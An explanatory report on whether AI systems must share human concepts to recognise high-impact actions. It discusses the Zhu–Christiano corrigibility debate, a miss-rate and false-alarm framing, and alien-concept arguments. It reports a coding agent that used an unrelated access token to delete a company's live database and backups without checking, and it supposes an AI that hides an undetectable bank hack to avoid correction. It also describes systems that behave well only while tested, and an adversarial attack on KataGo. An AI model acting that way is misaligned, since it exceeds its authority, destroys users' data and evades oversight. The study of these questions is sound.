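# Whether an AI System Must Model Human Cognition to Track Safety-Relevant Risks

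## The question and the terms needed to state it

AI agents are programs that act on people's behalf, for example by editing files, moving money or running commands on another company's servers. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few could do serious or lasting damage, so an agent needs some way to tell the difference before it acts. Researchers disagree about how much it has to know about human minds to do that. An early example of this disagreement is in the comments under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), where Alex Zhu argued that an agent can recognise dangerous actions reliably only if it represents the world as people do. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose plans Wei Dai was criticising, replied that simpler signs of danger mostly suffice.

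On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science reported the account of its founder, Jer Crane, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Crane, Railway's setup required no confirmation, and the call that deleted the volume also erased the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to pick up their cars. Railway later said that it had restored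 the data.

Knowing that the volume served the live database, which is a fact about servers, would have been enough for the agent to stop. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, quoted the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence about what went on inside the system, since Live Science cautions that models generate such apologies from patterns in their training data and in the conversation. The agent could also have stopped without knowing what the volume served, if it had treated every deletion of unknown scope as a reason to ask. Neither route takes much insight into people beyond the obvious fact that a car rental firm wants to keep its bookings.

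In other cases, an AI can go wrong because it does not know enough about the user. Wei Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks undetectably into a bank, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. It could know everything about the bank's computers and still miss the problem. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, says that a well-meaning assistant may fail to see that an action has a certain side effect, or may see the side effect but fail to realise that the person it works for would think it bad. Zhu's argument is mostly about ignorance of the person.

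### High-impact calibration

Zhu gave the requirement a definition. Take an agent A who is pursuing some values V, and an AI system S that assists A. A is the principal, the person or group for whom the system acts. S is *high-impact calibrated* for A if it catches nearly all the actions that A would consider high-impact in the light of V. When such an action comes up, the chance that S labels it high-impact must be 1 − ε or more, where ε is a small number. In symbols:

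P(S flags the action | A would consider it high-impact with respect to V) ≥ 1 − ε

In the PocketOS case, A is Crane, V includes his customers' bookings, and S is the coding agent. Crane would have called the deletion high-impact if asked.

Much hangs on the words "would consider". The principal need not have judged the action, or even thought of it, so anyone who wants to check the condition has to estimate what the principal would have thought. The standard is also the principal's opinion and not the true stakes. Zhu conceded that human notions of high impact are often wrong, and a system that matched them perfectly would inherit the blind spots. Nor does the definition settle which actions the probability ranges over. A system might meet the bound easily on a day's routine work and miss it badly on the rare strange request. (The word "calibrated" can mislead here too. Forecasters are calibrated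 when the things to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and Zhu's condition asks for nothing of that sort.)

A larger gap is that the condition limits only misses. A system that flags every action, down to opening a text file, satisfies it with ε equal to zero, and nobody could use that system. A usable requirement needs a second bound, which Zhu did not state:

P(S flags the action | A would not consider it high-impact) ≤ δ

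The system's miss rate is the share of high-impact actions it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate, δ, is the share of harmless actions it flags. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, five of them high-impact, and δ is 5%. The principal then gets about 50 needless interruptions and at most five that matter. The principal may well soon start approving requests without reading them, and the low miss rate would then offer no protection.

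The thread contains the same trade-off. Wei Dai argued that an AI much worse than a typical person at modelling its user must either refuse requests that call for such modelling or make many more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano doubted that such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since modelling the user well is only one of many properties that affect how dangerous an AI is. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, however, he says that an assistant should decide whether to ask the user a question by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

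If only the rate of missed risks has to be low, a system does not need to model human cognition, because it can flag everything. Whether it needs such a model becomes a hard question only when the rate of false alarms has to be low too.

### What "modelling human cognition" can mean

The phrase covers at least four things, and evidence for the need of one is not evidence for the need of the others.

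*Sharing human representations* means having the internal categories and features by which people divide up the world. Zhu's claim is about these representations, which he also calls "ontologies". For example, a person who runs a rental business thinks of "our customers' bookings" as a single thing to protect. Wiping the storage volume, corrupting the backups and cancelling the reservations one by one all count as losing the bookings, even though the commands look different. A system with the same category would group those actions together without anyone having to list them.

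A system *generalises as people do* if, given the same past examples, it extends them to a new case the way a person would. The term describes behaviour, and Zhu believes that this behaviour requires human representations. Christiano replied that shared representations are not the only reason a system might generalise robustly. High-impact calibration also requires only one label to generalise, so a system could agree with people about which new actions are momentous while differing from them about almost everything else.

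A system can also *predict human judgements from outside*, forecasting from data whether a person would consider something potentially catastrophic, much as it might forecast tomorrow's weather. Any part of a system that predicts or imitates human judgement, preference or behaviour is a human model, and Christiano had this predictive kind in mind. He objected that the AI Zhu feared would be worse than machine-learning systems that already existed in 2018 at predicting which cases people consider potentially catastrophic.

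The most demanding reading requires *a human-like architecture*, meaning that the system is built or organised the way a human mind is. Zhu suspected that even comprehending some tacit knowledge might require such an architecture. He thought that an assistant that started as a copy of its user could be trusted to predict the user's judgements, but that one trained from scratch could not.

A system can predict human judgments from outside without sharing human representations, as one of Zhu's own examples shows. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs can do well at giving ordinary photographs the labels that people would give them. People take a photograph to be a projection of solid objects in a physical world. Zhu wrote that the classifiers of the time did not, and that an overlay of random patterns could therefore easily fool them.

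But the example also supports Zhu's position, because no test on ordinary photographs would have exposed the difference. It appears under distributional shift, when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on. A system that flags dangerous actions might likewise score well on familiar commands but fail on an unfamiliar one, which may be the one that causes harm. The central question in the dispute is whether prediction from outside can stay accurate in such cases without shared representations.

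### Recognising a danger and caring about it

High-impact calibration is a property of a classifier. A system could correctly label an action as disastrous for its principal and take it anyway, because it can know what people value without being motivated by it. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses motives. How human-like a system's categories need to be is a separate question, which arises even for a system with faultless motives.

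Christiano makes the same distinction in his definition of alignment, which covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, he writes that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If H prefers oranges and the AI buys apples because it believes H likes apples, the AI is aligned but mistaken. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property.

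A *benign error* is a harmful mistake by a system that is trying to do what its principal wants. "Benign" describes only the motive, and Christiano accepts that an AI could in principle kill everyone by such a mistake. In the bank example, the same behaviour may or may not be a benign error, depending on the AI's motive. If the AI hacks the bank because it has no idea that the user would object, Christiano counts that as a failure of competence, which he expects a competent agent to avoid. If it keeps the hack undetectable because it knows the user would otherwise step in and correct it, something is wrong with what it is trying to do.

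Wei Dai was not satisfied with this definition. Suppose a system uses a hand-written algorithm to infer what the user wants, and the algorithm is usually right but overlooks one thing the user cares about deeply. Christiano would call that system aligned. Wei Dai thought that some kind or severity of error must rule out saying the system was "trying" to do what the user wanted, but he could not tell where that point lay. Christiano agreed that his definition was imprecise and had no better one to offer. The distinction is still useful to people who build these systems, because better information can correct a benign error but does not help with a system that hides what it is doing.

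On its engineering blog, Anthropic sorts the causes of harmful actions by agents along similar lines. It lists four: overeager behaviour, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorised to solve a problem; honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test resource; prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page; and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion looks like a mixture of overeagerness and honest mistake, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose and was wrong about what the deletion would affect.

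The remaining term is *corrigible*. The proposal to make highly capable AIs corrigible, or "able to be corrected", dates from 2014, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Technical work often uses the term in roughly that sense. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. Christiano uses the term more broadly in his post *Corrigibility*, for systems that help people find and correct their mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, and remain in effective control. In this report, a corrigible system is one disposed to help its principal stay informed and in charge, and to accept correction.

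Corrigibility in this sense is a disposition, and a disposition to consult the principal before momentous steps does not help when the system fails to recognize that a step is momentous. Zhu at first wrote that corrigibility "depends critically" on high-impact calibration. Christiano objected that overlooking a morally important decision does not make a system incorrigible. Zhu then restated his point, saying that even a corrigible AI would be unsafe without high-impact calibration. That version is the one worth testing because it does not depend on how one defines corrigibility.

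### Where the question arose

Wei Dai's post was about iterated amplification, a research plan of Christiano's. Many copies of a weak but trustworthy assistant work together on a task by breaking it into pieces. A new system learns to do what the group can do, and the cycle repeats with the new system. One version of the plan shows the human overseer it relies on only small pieces at a time, to keep strange or hostile inputs from corrupting the overseer.

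Wei Dai's worry was about what gets lost in the pieces. A skilled translator cannot write down everything that goes into translating a sentence, and can use that knowledge only when looking at the whole sentence. He thought that being helpful was similar. It draws on a sense of what people are like, on a way of building up a picture of this particular user, and on judgement about how to balance the user's concerns, and introspection gives little access to any of them. An overseer who sees only fragments would end up overly literal, and would misread requests without realising it. He concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely, at least not in any way that was clear to him. (He later added a note that he had not used the word quite as Christiano did.)

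Zhu's comment generalised the worry beyond the details of the plan. If people use tacit knowledge to recognise a grave decision, then any assistant whose mind starts out very different from its principal's may lack that knowledge, whether or not anyone has divided the task. His six-step argument runs from the danger of missing high-impact actions to the difficulty of learning human representations at all.

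In the same thread, Christiano wrote that to show an aligned system avoids catastrophe, one has to assume something about "what the AI is able to notice", for example that it is likely to notice if a plan works by killing a person. He thought one could verify some of these assumptions empirically, and that some would be false in particular situations. He still left the problem of what an AI fails to notice outside his own research. He saw no clever way to remove it without making the AI less competitive, a well-motivated human assistant would face it too, and he had little reason to think it especially serious compared with an AI's other mistakes. Subtle benign errors that end in catastrophe seemed quite rare to him.

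Zhu expected them by default from any AI that worked on sufficiently general and open-ended tasks without generalising as people do. A few months later, he clearly stated the opposing position in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which he wrote to explain Christiano's views and which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of them. According to the FAQ, an assistant may get the fine details of human values wrong as long as it avoids major catastrophes, which are "pretty obvious".

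## The argument that a system must share human representations

Zhu laid out his argument in six steps. He called them intuitions, kept them to a high-level sketch, and asked Christiano whether any of them was badly wrong. With step 2 in its revised form, they are:

1. A system that is not high-impact calibrated can make catastrophic errors.
2. Even a corrigible system is unsafe without high-impact calibration, because it has to know when to check with its principal.
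3. To learn high-impact calibration, a system has to generalise correctly from examples of high-impact and low-impact actions, and keep doing so under distributional shift.
4. To generalise that robustly, it needs the representations that the principal uses.
5. It cannot learn those representations unless it knows how to pursue the principal's values the way the principal does.
6. If its "brain" starts out very different from the principal's, it cannot model the principal's representations unless it is significantly smarter than the principal.

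Zhu concludes from these steps that any AI trained from scratch will be either "too dumb to understand you, or too smart to be trustworthy". In this argument, an AI no smarter than its principal cannot learn the principal's representations, so it generalises wrongly in unfamiliar cases and takes some high-impact actions without asking because it doesn't recognise them as high-impact. A much smarter AI may be able to learn the representations, but the principal then has to trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

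The second half of the dilemma holds only if people cannot trust a system much smarter than they are, a premise that is not among the six steps. Zhu took this premise for granted. Christiano's research plan was largely an attempt to show that it need not be true.

Zhu saw three possible ways to avoid the conclusion and asked Christiano which one he had in mind. The AI might learn human representations as it grows more intelligent, and reach a "sweet spot" where it understands human values but is not yet vastly superintelligent. It might never learn them, but have such a limited range of actions that none of its plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Or one of the argument's steps might be wrong. Christiano replied that he disagreed with steps 2, 4 and 5 and with the conclusion, but said this might depend on how Zhu defined his terms.

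### The support from tacit knowledge

Zhu's case for steps 4 and 5 rests on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot easily put into words. One of his examples, which he said was real, is a socially awkward friend who brings slips of paper with him on dates. The slips have clever replies written on them, and he reads from them when his date says something he has no answer to. Zhu thought it would be fairly easy to persuade him to stop, because he would accept that pulling out slips of paper is jarring and might make his date feel bad. It is much harder to convey what is wrong with it in a way that also keeps him from making similar mistakes, such as memorising the replies and reciting them.

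A developer who corrects an AI agent has the same problem. After the PocketOS incident, someone could train the agent never to delete a storage volume without asking. The agent could learn a lesson about deleting volumes or one about destroying a customer's records, because the correction is consistent with both. If it learned only the first, it might still overwrite the volume with blank data.

Zhu also gave the example of an engineer who is building a self-driving car and relies on the kind of image classifier that random patterns can fool. He thought these patterns can fool the classifier because it lacks the human understanding of pictures as views of solid objects. He doubted that a large collection of images and a series of small fixes would give it that understanding, but he allowed that a system might acquire it without having a body.

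Christiano accepted that examples like these may be good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, and he agreed that AI systems are likely to generalise differently from humans. But he did not think this meant an AI needs human representations to be safe. The friend's mistakes lost him a date, and getting a subtle social judgement wrong is different from failing to notice a disaster.

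The image classifier is a more serious example, since a car that misreads a road sign can kill someone. But the classifier may not fail for the reason Zhu gave. In another exchange that year, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by present methods would keep "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, training on altered images would probably work. If he was right, the weakness Zhu pointed to comes from too small a network and too little data. But a larger network might succeed because it had learned to represent solid objects, so its success alone would not show whether step 4 is true.

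### Errors, and the duty to ask

Step 1 is hard to deny, because it claims only that catastrophic errors *can* occur, which is also true of calibrated systems. Suppose ε is 1% and a system meets 100 high-impact actions, with an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The safety that a given ε provides therefore depends on how often high-impact actions come up and how bad a miss would be. Zhu called the errors he feared "black swans", meaning rare events with extreme consequences. Christiano thought that catastrophes from subtle benign errors were rare enough to be a much smaller problem than misaligned motives, so he could accept step 1 without much worry.

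His objection to the original step 2, that overlooking a morally important decision is not incorrigible, used the example of "mindcrime", here meaning running simulations so detailed that the simulated minds can suffer. An AI might do this without realising that it matters morally, and so never think to ask anyone. Christiano agreed that this could destroy a great deal of value.

Christiano listed several more decisions that a well-meaning AI might get wrong. For example, it might make a binding agreement with a competitor that its principals would later regret, or wrongly give in to a credible threat to blow up the world. He did not count these as alignment failures, since people will face such problems whether or not they build an AI. Zhu clarified that these were the sort of mistakes he had in mind, and said that an AI should consult its principal before taking any such step. Christiano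 agreed about consulting, but thought that simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would mostly be enough to prompt it.

Revised in this way, step 2 is plausible for a system that acts on its own judgement, but it fails where something else would catch the system's mistakes. If Railway had required a person to confirm the deletion of a volume, Crane would have kept his data even with an equally badly calibrated agent. This is close to Zhu's second way out, in which the AI's range of actions is so limited that it cannot do much harm.

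### What generalising correctly involves

Step 3 concerns systems that learn to recognise high-impact actions from examples. "Generalise" can mean doing well on new cases of the same sort as the training examples, which is what most machine learning tests measure, or doing well on cases of a sort the system has never seen. A participant in an online discussion of value learning illustrated the difference with a system trained to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. If the system has only memorised which picture goes with which output, it will fail when shown 33, however good it is at reading sloppy handwriting.

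Zhu's argument depends on the second kind of generalisation, and he is probably right that an agent with broad responsibilities will face cases that call for it. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that distributional shift is inevitable in general settings, and that many safety failures are failures to generalise correctly under it. Unlike Zhu, he recommends that researchers work on systems that detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, because he thinks no reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training) can be correct for every situation in advance.

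This is a problem for step 3. A system that flags every unfamiliar action could have a very low miss rate without generalising anything about danger to new cases. It would also raise false alarms, and their number would depend on how often harmless actions look unfamiliar. So correct generalisation is necessary only if the principal cannot tolerate the interruptions that caution would cause. Caution can also fail, because the system may not notice that a case is unfamiliar. For example, an agent that mistakes a live database for a test database will not flag deleting it as unusual.

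### Whether this takes the principal's representations

The best argument for step 4 is that examples alone never determine how to extend them. In the same discussion of value learning, a participant pointed out that whatever a system does beyond its training data has to come from its design and training procedure, since the data are compatible with many extensions. For example, if someone wants to stay healthy, "keep this person healthy" and "keep these organs in their normal state" lead to nearly the same actions today. If machines could replace organs, the person might be happy to become a cyborg, but a system that had learned the second description would try to prevent it. Past examples would not have revealed the difference. A system that categorizes the world as the person does would make the right choice.

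Christiano replies to step 4 that a system might generalise robustly for reasons other than sharing the principal's representations. In the binary example, the system needs a grasp of binary arithmetic, which is not especially human. The reply is strongest when the danger depends on facts about the world, such as which server holds the live data. It is weaker when the danger depends on what the principal cares about, because the correct label is then the principal's own opinion.

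Christiano's deeper objection was that safety should not depend on detailed claims about how an AI will generalise to new cases. Zhu had argued that an AI doing sufficiently open-ended work must generalise like a human to be safe. In response, Christiano linked to a post in which he distinguishes a *performance guarantee*, that an AI does well on average, from a *control guarantee*, that it behaves reasonably even in the worst case.

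Christiano said that only the training distribution matters for the performance guarantee. He planned to keep collecting the problems the system actually faces and training it on them, so that the training distribution would follow the real one as it changed. The control guarantee has to hold for every input, including strange ones, but it requires much less. The system may do a strange task badly, as long as people can recover from the failure. Christiano did not think that generalising like a human was the only strategy for achieving this, or even an especially promising one.

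A commenter on the post expressed the combination as a formula. Let π be the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action *a* when it observes *o*. Let *f* score how well an action performs the task and *c* score how catastrophic the system's behaviour is. The policy's overall value is then

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − maxₒ c(o, π(o))

The first term is an average over the observations the system is likely to encounter, so one bad answer among thousands hardly matters. The second term takes the worst case over all possible observations, so a single observation that would lead the system to do something catastrophic determines the whole penalty, however unlikely that observation is. The commenter doubted that these two terms capture everything people want from an AI, since the value of one action often depends on others (one wrong character can crash a whole program). Christiano accepted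 that the resulting system would fall short of the best possible one. He was trying to rule out the class of failures he thinks of as alignment failures.

Neither guarantee necessarily rules out the error that Zhu feared. The error happens in an unfamiliar case, so good average performance on familiar cases does not exclude it. It is also benign, and participants in the discussion took the control guarantee to rule out "incorrigible optimization", in which an AI works against the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano seems to have seen the gap, because he told Zhu that he assumed Zhu wanted a different kind of guarantee. One could extend *c* to cover benign catastrophes, but then something has to determine which actions are catastrophic, even for inputs that no human will review, which is again the problem of high-impact calibration.

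Still, the extended guarantee could be easier to meet than step 4 implies. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that a system's idea of a catastrophe does not have to match people's exactly. The system can leave a very wide margin around anything that might be irreversibly destructive, and he hoped that this would not make its ordinary tasks much harder. For example, an agent that asks before every deletion does not need to know which files its principal values most. But a margin helps only if the system has some idea of where the danger lies. An AI with no notion that simulated minds can suffer would not know what to avoid.

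### Learning another mind's categories

Even if a system needs the principal's representations, it might be able to learn them. According to step 5, it can learn them only if it knows how to pursue the principal's values as the principal does. Zhu's reason was that people get their categories from their particular ways of solving problems, often through direct contact with the world as human beings. Christiano answered that he did not understand what the step meant or why it might be true.

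Step 5 looks too strong as a general rule. A nurse can often tell what the surgeon would consider an emergency without being able to perform the operation. New employees learn which decisions to take to their manager long before they could do the manager's job. If the step were true, an assistant that knew when to ask would already know how to pursue the principal's values as the principal would, and would seldom need the answer. Zhu could reply that nurses and surgeons both have human brains and have lived human lives, so an AI may be unable to learn what a nurse can learn by watching. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend mainly on step 6.

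An objection from the discussion of value learning applies to both steps. Human brains also differ in how they encode the world. If such differences made it impossible to learn someone's values, visitors to a foreign country could not learn the values of the people there, yet those who make an honest effort can do so reasonably well.

The first part of the answer was that people who agree about everyday cases can end up far apart on new ones, such as imaginary moral dilemmas or visions of an ideal society. The second was that a visitor who learns a foreigner's values well enough to extend them to new questions has probably done so by learning the foreigner's concepts, mostly through conversation. Someone who saw only a snippet of the foreigner's behaviour would do much worse, and many proposals for teaching values to AI put the AI in that position.

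This defends step 4 but weakens the rest of the argument. The visitor starts with different concepts and acquires the foreigner's without needing to be smarter than the foreigner. Step 6 then depends on the claim that the gap between an AI and a person is too wide to cross in the same way. The first part of the answer also lowers the standard an AI has to meet. If people with similar brains disagree about unfamiliar cases, a human assistant would miss some high-impact actions too, and it would be unreasonable to demand a near-zero miss rate from an AI before calling it as safe as a human assistant.

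Wei Dai shared the worry behind step 6. People have a lot of built-in machinery for modelling other people, and it seemed to him that an AI without it would need superhuman speed or intelligence to work everything out from scratch. Christiano was not convinced that a roughly human-level AI would be worse than people at this. He expected its skill to depend mostly on the model's capacity and on what developers use that capacity for, such as making many predictions about humans or about physical systems. The obvious way to test this now is with systems trained on huge amounts of human writing.

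A further difficulty is that the word "smarter" treats intelligence as a single quantity. Christiano complained that Zhu was imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb" in others. Wei Dai asked why that was implausible, since a training method might work much better for some skills than for others. A system that was good at modelling people but otherwise unremarkable would escape Zhu's dilemma, while one that was brilliant at computer security but poor at modelling people would have the drawbacks of both sides, because it could do enormous damage without recognising it.

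Christiano's plan also challenges the unstated premise that nobody can trust a system much smarter than its principal. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a process in which developers would begin with a system so limited that its overseer could recognise anything dangerous it might do. Each new system would be stronger than a single copy of the previous one, but much weaker than a team of those copies working together to check its reasoning. The human at the start of the chain would never have to evaluate a far superior mind alone. The assistant would not have to think like its principal, as long as it reasoned in ways the principal approved of. The FAQ leaves open whether good behaviour would survive each round of this process.

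### If an AI's concepts are alien

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) reach a version of step 4 through the study of language. By "content" they mean what a system's outputs or internal states represent, and content is alien if no human concept matches it. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger for unknown reasons. An AI searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances. The factor might be real and important even though no human word or phrase picks it out.

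Cappelen and Dever apply the idea to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, the fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. People can give a system exactly that rule only if it shares their concepts of injury and harm. Cappelen and Dever conclude that people have to settle whether an AI's contents are alien before they can even think about aligning it.

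A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk, because it might be using human words for a category of its own. Similarly, a safety monitor's "high-impact" label might stand for something that usually accompanies high impact, such as commands of a certain form. The principal would not find out until a high-impact action lacked that feature or a low-impact action had it.

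Cappelen and Dever nevertheless think that alien concepts would not be a reason to give up on the First Law. They propose two general ways of coping with alien content. *Bridging* means finding a human concept that corresponds well enough to the alien one because the two are similar, overlap, or play the same role in guiding thought and action. *Integration* means that people acquire the alien concept themselves. For the First Law, they suggest looking for one of the AI's concepts that is suitably related to harm. One could check whether facts about human flourishing determine what the alien concept means, and compare its role with the one that the difference between flourishing and non-flourishing lives plays for people.

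If this works, step 4 is too strong, since a related concept would do in place of a shared one. But the relation has to hold in the cases that matter. If an AI's closest match for harm were damage to living tissue, it would correctly classify stabbings as harmful, but it would also wrongly classify surgery as harmful and emptying someone's bank account as harmless. An AI with a closer match would make fewer mistakes, but they might still be concentrated in unusual situations, where nobody had compared the two concepts.

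Defining harm as whatever the principal would call harm does not avoid this difficulty. Cappelen and Dever describe the reverse case, in which people defer to an AI by inventing a word, "gloobish", for whatever feature it picks out when its red light flashes. They call this *semantic deference* and consider it inadequate for most purposes, because the speakers still have no idea what the feature is. An AI that defers to its principal in the same way has a correct definition of harm but can apply it to a new case only by predicting the principal's verdict or asking for it.

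Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien content is possible. They are fairly hopeful about the AI systems they discuss, which people built for human purposes, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. They call these systems "fundamentally different, but not alien". So their paper explains what would go wrong if step 4's requirement were not met, but gives little reason to expect that it won't be met.

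### What would refute the argument

Step 1 claims only that something can happen, so no experiment could refute it. Whether step 2 holds depends on how a particular system is set up, and one can check it by asking what would stop a harmful action if the system failed to flag it. The remaining steps are empirical claims about what learning systems can do.

A system that simply flagged whatever was unfamiliar, and kept its miss and false-alarm rates low in real use, would refute step 3. A system that could not do its principal's job, but had learned the categories the principal uses to recognise grave decisions, would refute step 5. Step 6 would fail if a system that started out very different from a human brain modelled human categories accurately without being significantly smarter than people.

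Step 4 is the hardest of these to test. It would be undermined if a system with clearly non-human representations still recognised kinds of high-impact action missing from its training, without raising too many false alarms. But researchers would need to show independently that its representations were not human, for example by looking at how it groups things unrelated to danger. Otherwise a defender of the step could take every success as proof that the system shared human representations, which would make the step impossible to refute.

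The premise about trust is even harder to test, because a much smarter system with bad motives could behave well as long as it believed people were testing it.

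## Deciding which tasks need human-like judgement

Zhu thought the danger of an AI's ignorance of its principal, the person it works for, varied from case to case. He suggested asking how well the system can learn the principal's representations, and how catastrophic its mistakes might be if it learns them imperfectly. Imperfect learning matters only if the resulting mistakes could do serious harm, so a developer can make a system safer either by improving its learning or by limiting the harm its mistakes can do.

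### Zhu's three cases

In Zhu's mildest case, a programmer is building a web app meant to make its users happy. Zhu thought an ordinary AI system would plausibly get many of the programmer's representations right and many wrong. This did not worry him, because none of the mistakes seemed particularly catastrophic. At worst, the programmer would go back to an earlier version of the code.

In the second case a founder is looking for a new chief executive, so the "system" is another person. Zhu wrote that the newcomer usually lacks the founder's representations, and that the result is commonly catastrophic if the two are too different. One of his examples was Microsoft, where he thought Steve Ballmer raised revenue enormously but had little understanding of developers, and the company lost its technical edge. A handful of famous companies, chosen after the fact, can't show how often successors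 fail. The Microsoft example is also a problem for Zhu's argument, since Ballmer had a human brain and had worked alongside Bill Gates for two decades. If he still lacked the necessary understanding, then the system needs the representations of its particular principal, not just those that humans share.

Zhu added that a founder could get some use out of a badly matched successor by keeping a veto over every proposal. But the successor would then be chief executive in name only, and the founder would still do most of the thinking.

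The third case, which Zhu's six steps were about, is a general assistant, an AI that is trained to be corrigible and helps a person pursue whatever they value. He expected a very bad outcome if the assistant was not much smarter than the person but helped in very general ways and had significant autonomy. He expected the same from an AI that did a thousand years' worth of human thinking to decide whether a newly trained AI was corrigible, which he believed was part of Christiano's plan. Although that AI would only have to answer yes or no, no person could review all the reasoning behind its answer.

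### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Later in the thread, Zhu restated his position as four claims:

1. An AI needs to learn human representations in order to generalise as people do.
2. For sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, an AI needs to generalise as people do in order to be safe. Otherwise one should expect a catastrophe, possibly an existential one, from a benign error.
3. For a very broad range of narrow tasks, an AI can be safe without generalising as people do, or can easily learn to generalise that way. The board game Go is one such task. Proving theorems in set theory is probably another, and much of engineering automation may be too.
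4. To the extent that people can break a general task down into narrow tasks of this kind, an AI can learn it safely without human-like generalisation.

This position is more modest than the six-step argument, which made no exception for narrow tasks. Zhu believed that Christiano agreed with claims 3 and 4, and Christiano's reply disputed only claim 2. Zhu thought Christiano might either consider that claim false or accept it but set the bar for "sufficiently general" so high that people could split even a task like achieving global stability into safe, narrow pieces.

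Claim 4 is hard to deny because it applies only if a task can be split in the right way. Finding such a split is difficult because narrow pieces can together cause harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose one program lists the accounts that nobody has used for a year, and another deletes every account on any list it receives. Both work correctly, but together they delete the account of a customer who keeps old tax records there and has had no reason to open them. Whoever connected the two programs was responsible for recognising that an unused account can still matter. Splitting a task therefore leaves some of the judgement with the person or system that splits it.

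Christiano believed that experiments could help settle how far splitting tasks works. He hoped that tests done before anyone built very powerful AI would show clearly how complex tasks break down into simpler ones, and how the breakdown might lead an AI to work against its principal.

### How often well-meant catastrophes happen

Christiano guessed that Zhu was worried about a system that tries to do what people want but is too alien to tell which mistakes would be catastrophic for them. Such a system would probably make one of these mistakes if it had enough opportunities. Christiano thought he and Zhu mainly disagreed about how common these mistakes are, since he considered them rare and Zhu seemed to consider them extremely common. He said he might be missing a big class of them that was obvious to Zhu, and asked what kind of mistake Zhu had in mind.

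Neither Christiano nor Zhu gave a number, and "rare" can mean rare per action or rare per year. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that the system fails to predict. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%. With 100 such systems, at least one catastrophe in a year is almost certain. So these errors could be rare among an AI's actions, as Christiano claims, and Zhu could still be right to expect one.

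These figures are made up, and they give every action the same risk, when most actions of a real agent could not cause a catastrophe. The risk depends on how many actions could do grave harm, and developers have some control over that number. An agent that can read a company's files but not send money has far fewer chances to ruin the company.

Christiano's examples of benign catastrophes were mostly things like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and he did not think that making an AI generalise like a human was an especially good response to those. One reason is that recognising nuclear war as high-impact is easy. An accidental war is more likely to start because someone misreads the situation, for example by mistaking a sensor fault for an attack, and people can make that mistake too. Better sensors and more time to check would help more than human categories. Those categories would be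 more useful in Wei Dai's bank example, where the AI has its facts right but does not know that its user would object.

### How a superhuman Go program loses

Zhu's claim about Go can be tested, because researchers have spent years looking for positions in which a very strong program blunders and a person would not. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

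Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. As its results improved, it moved from an early, weak version of KataGo to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker.

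The new attacker first forms a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's stones now form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside, and KataGo does not rescue them despite many chances. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. It often does not recognise that it is losing until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

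The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

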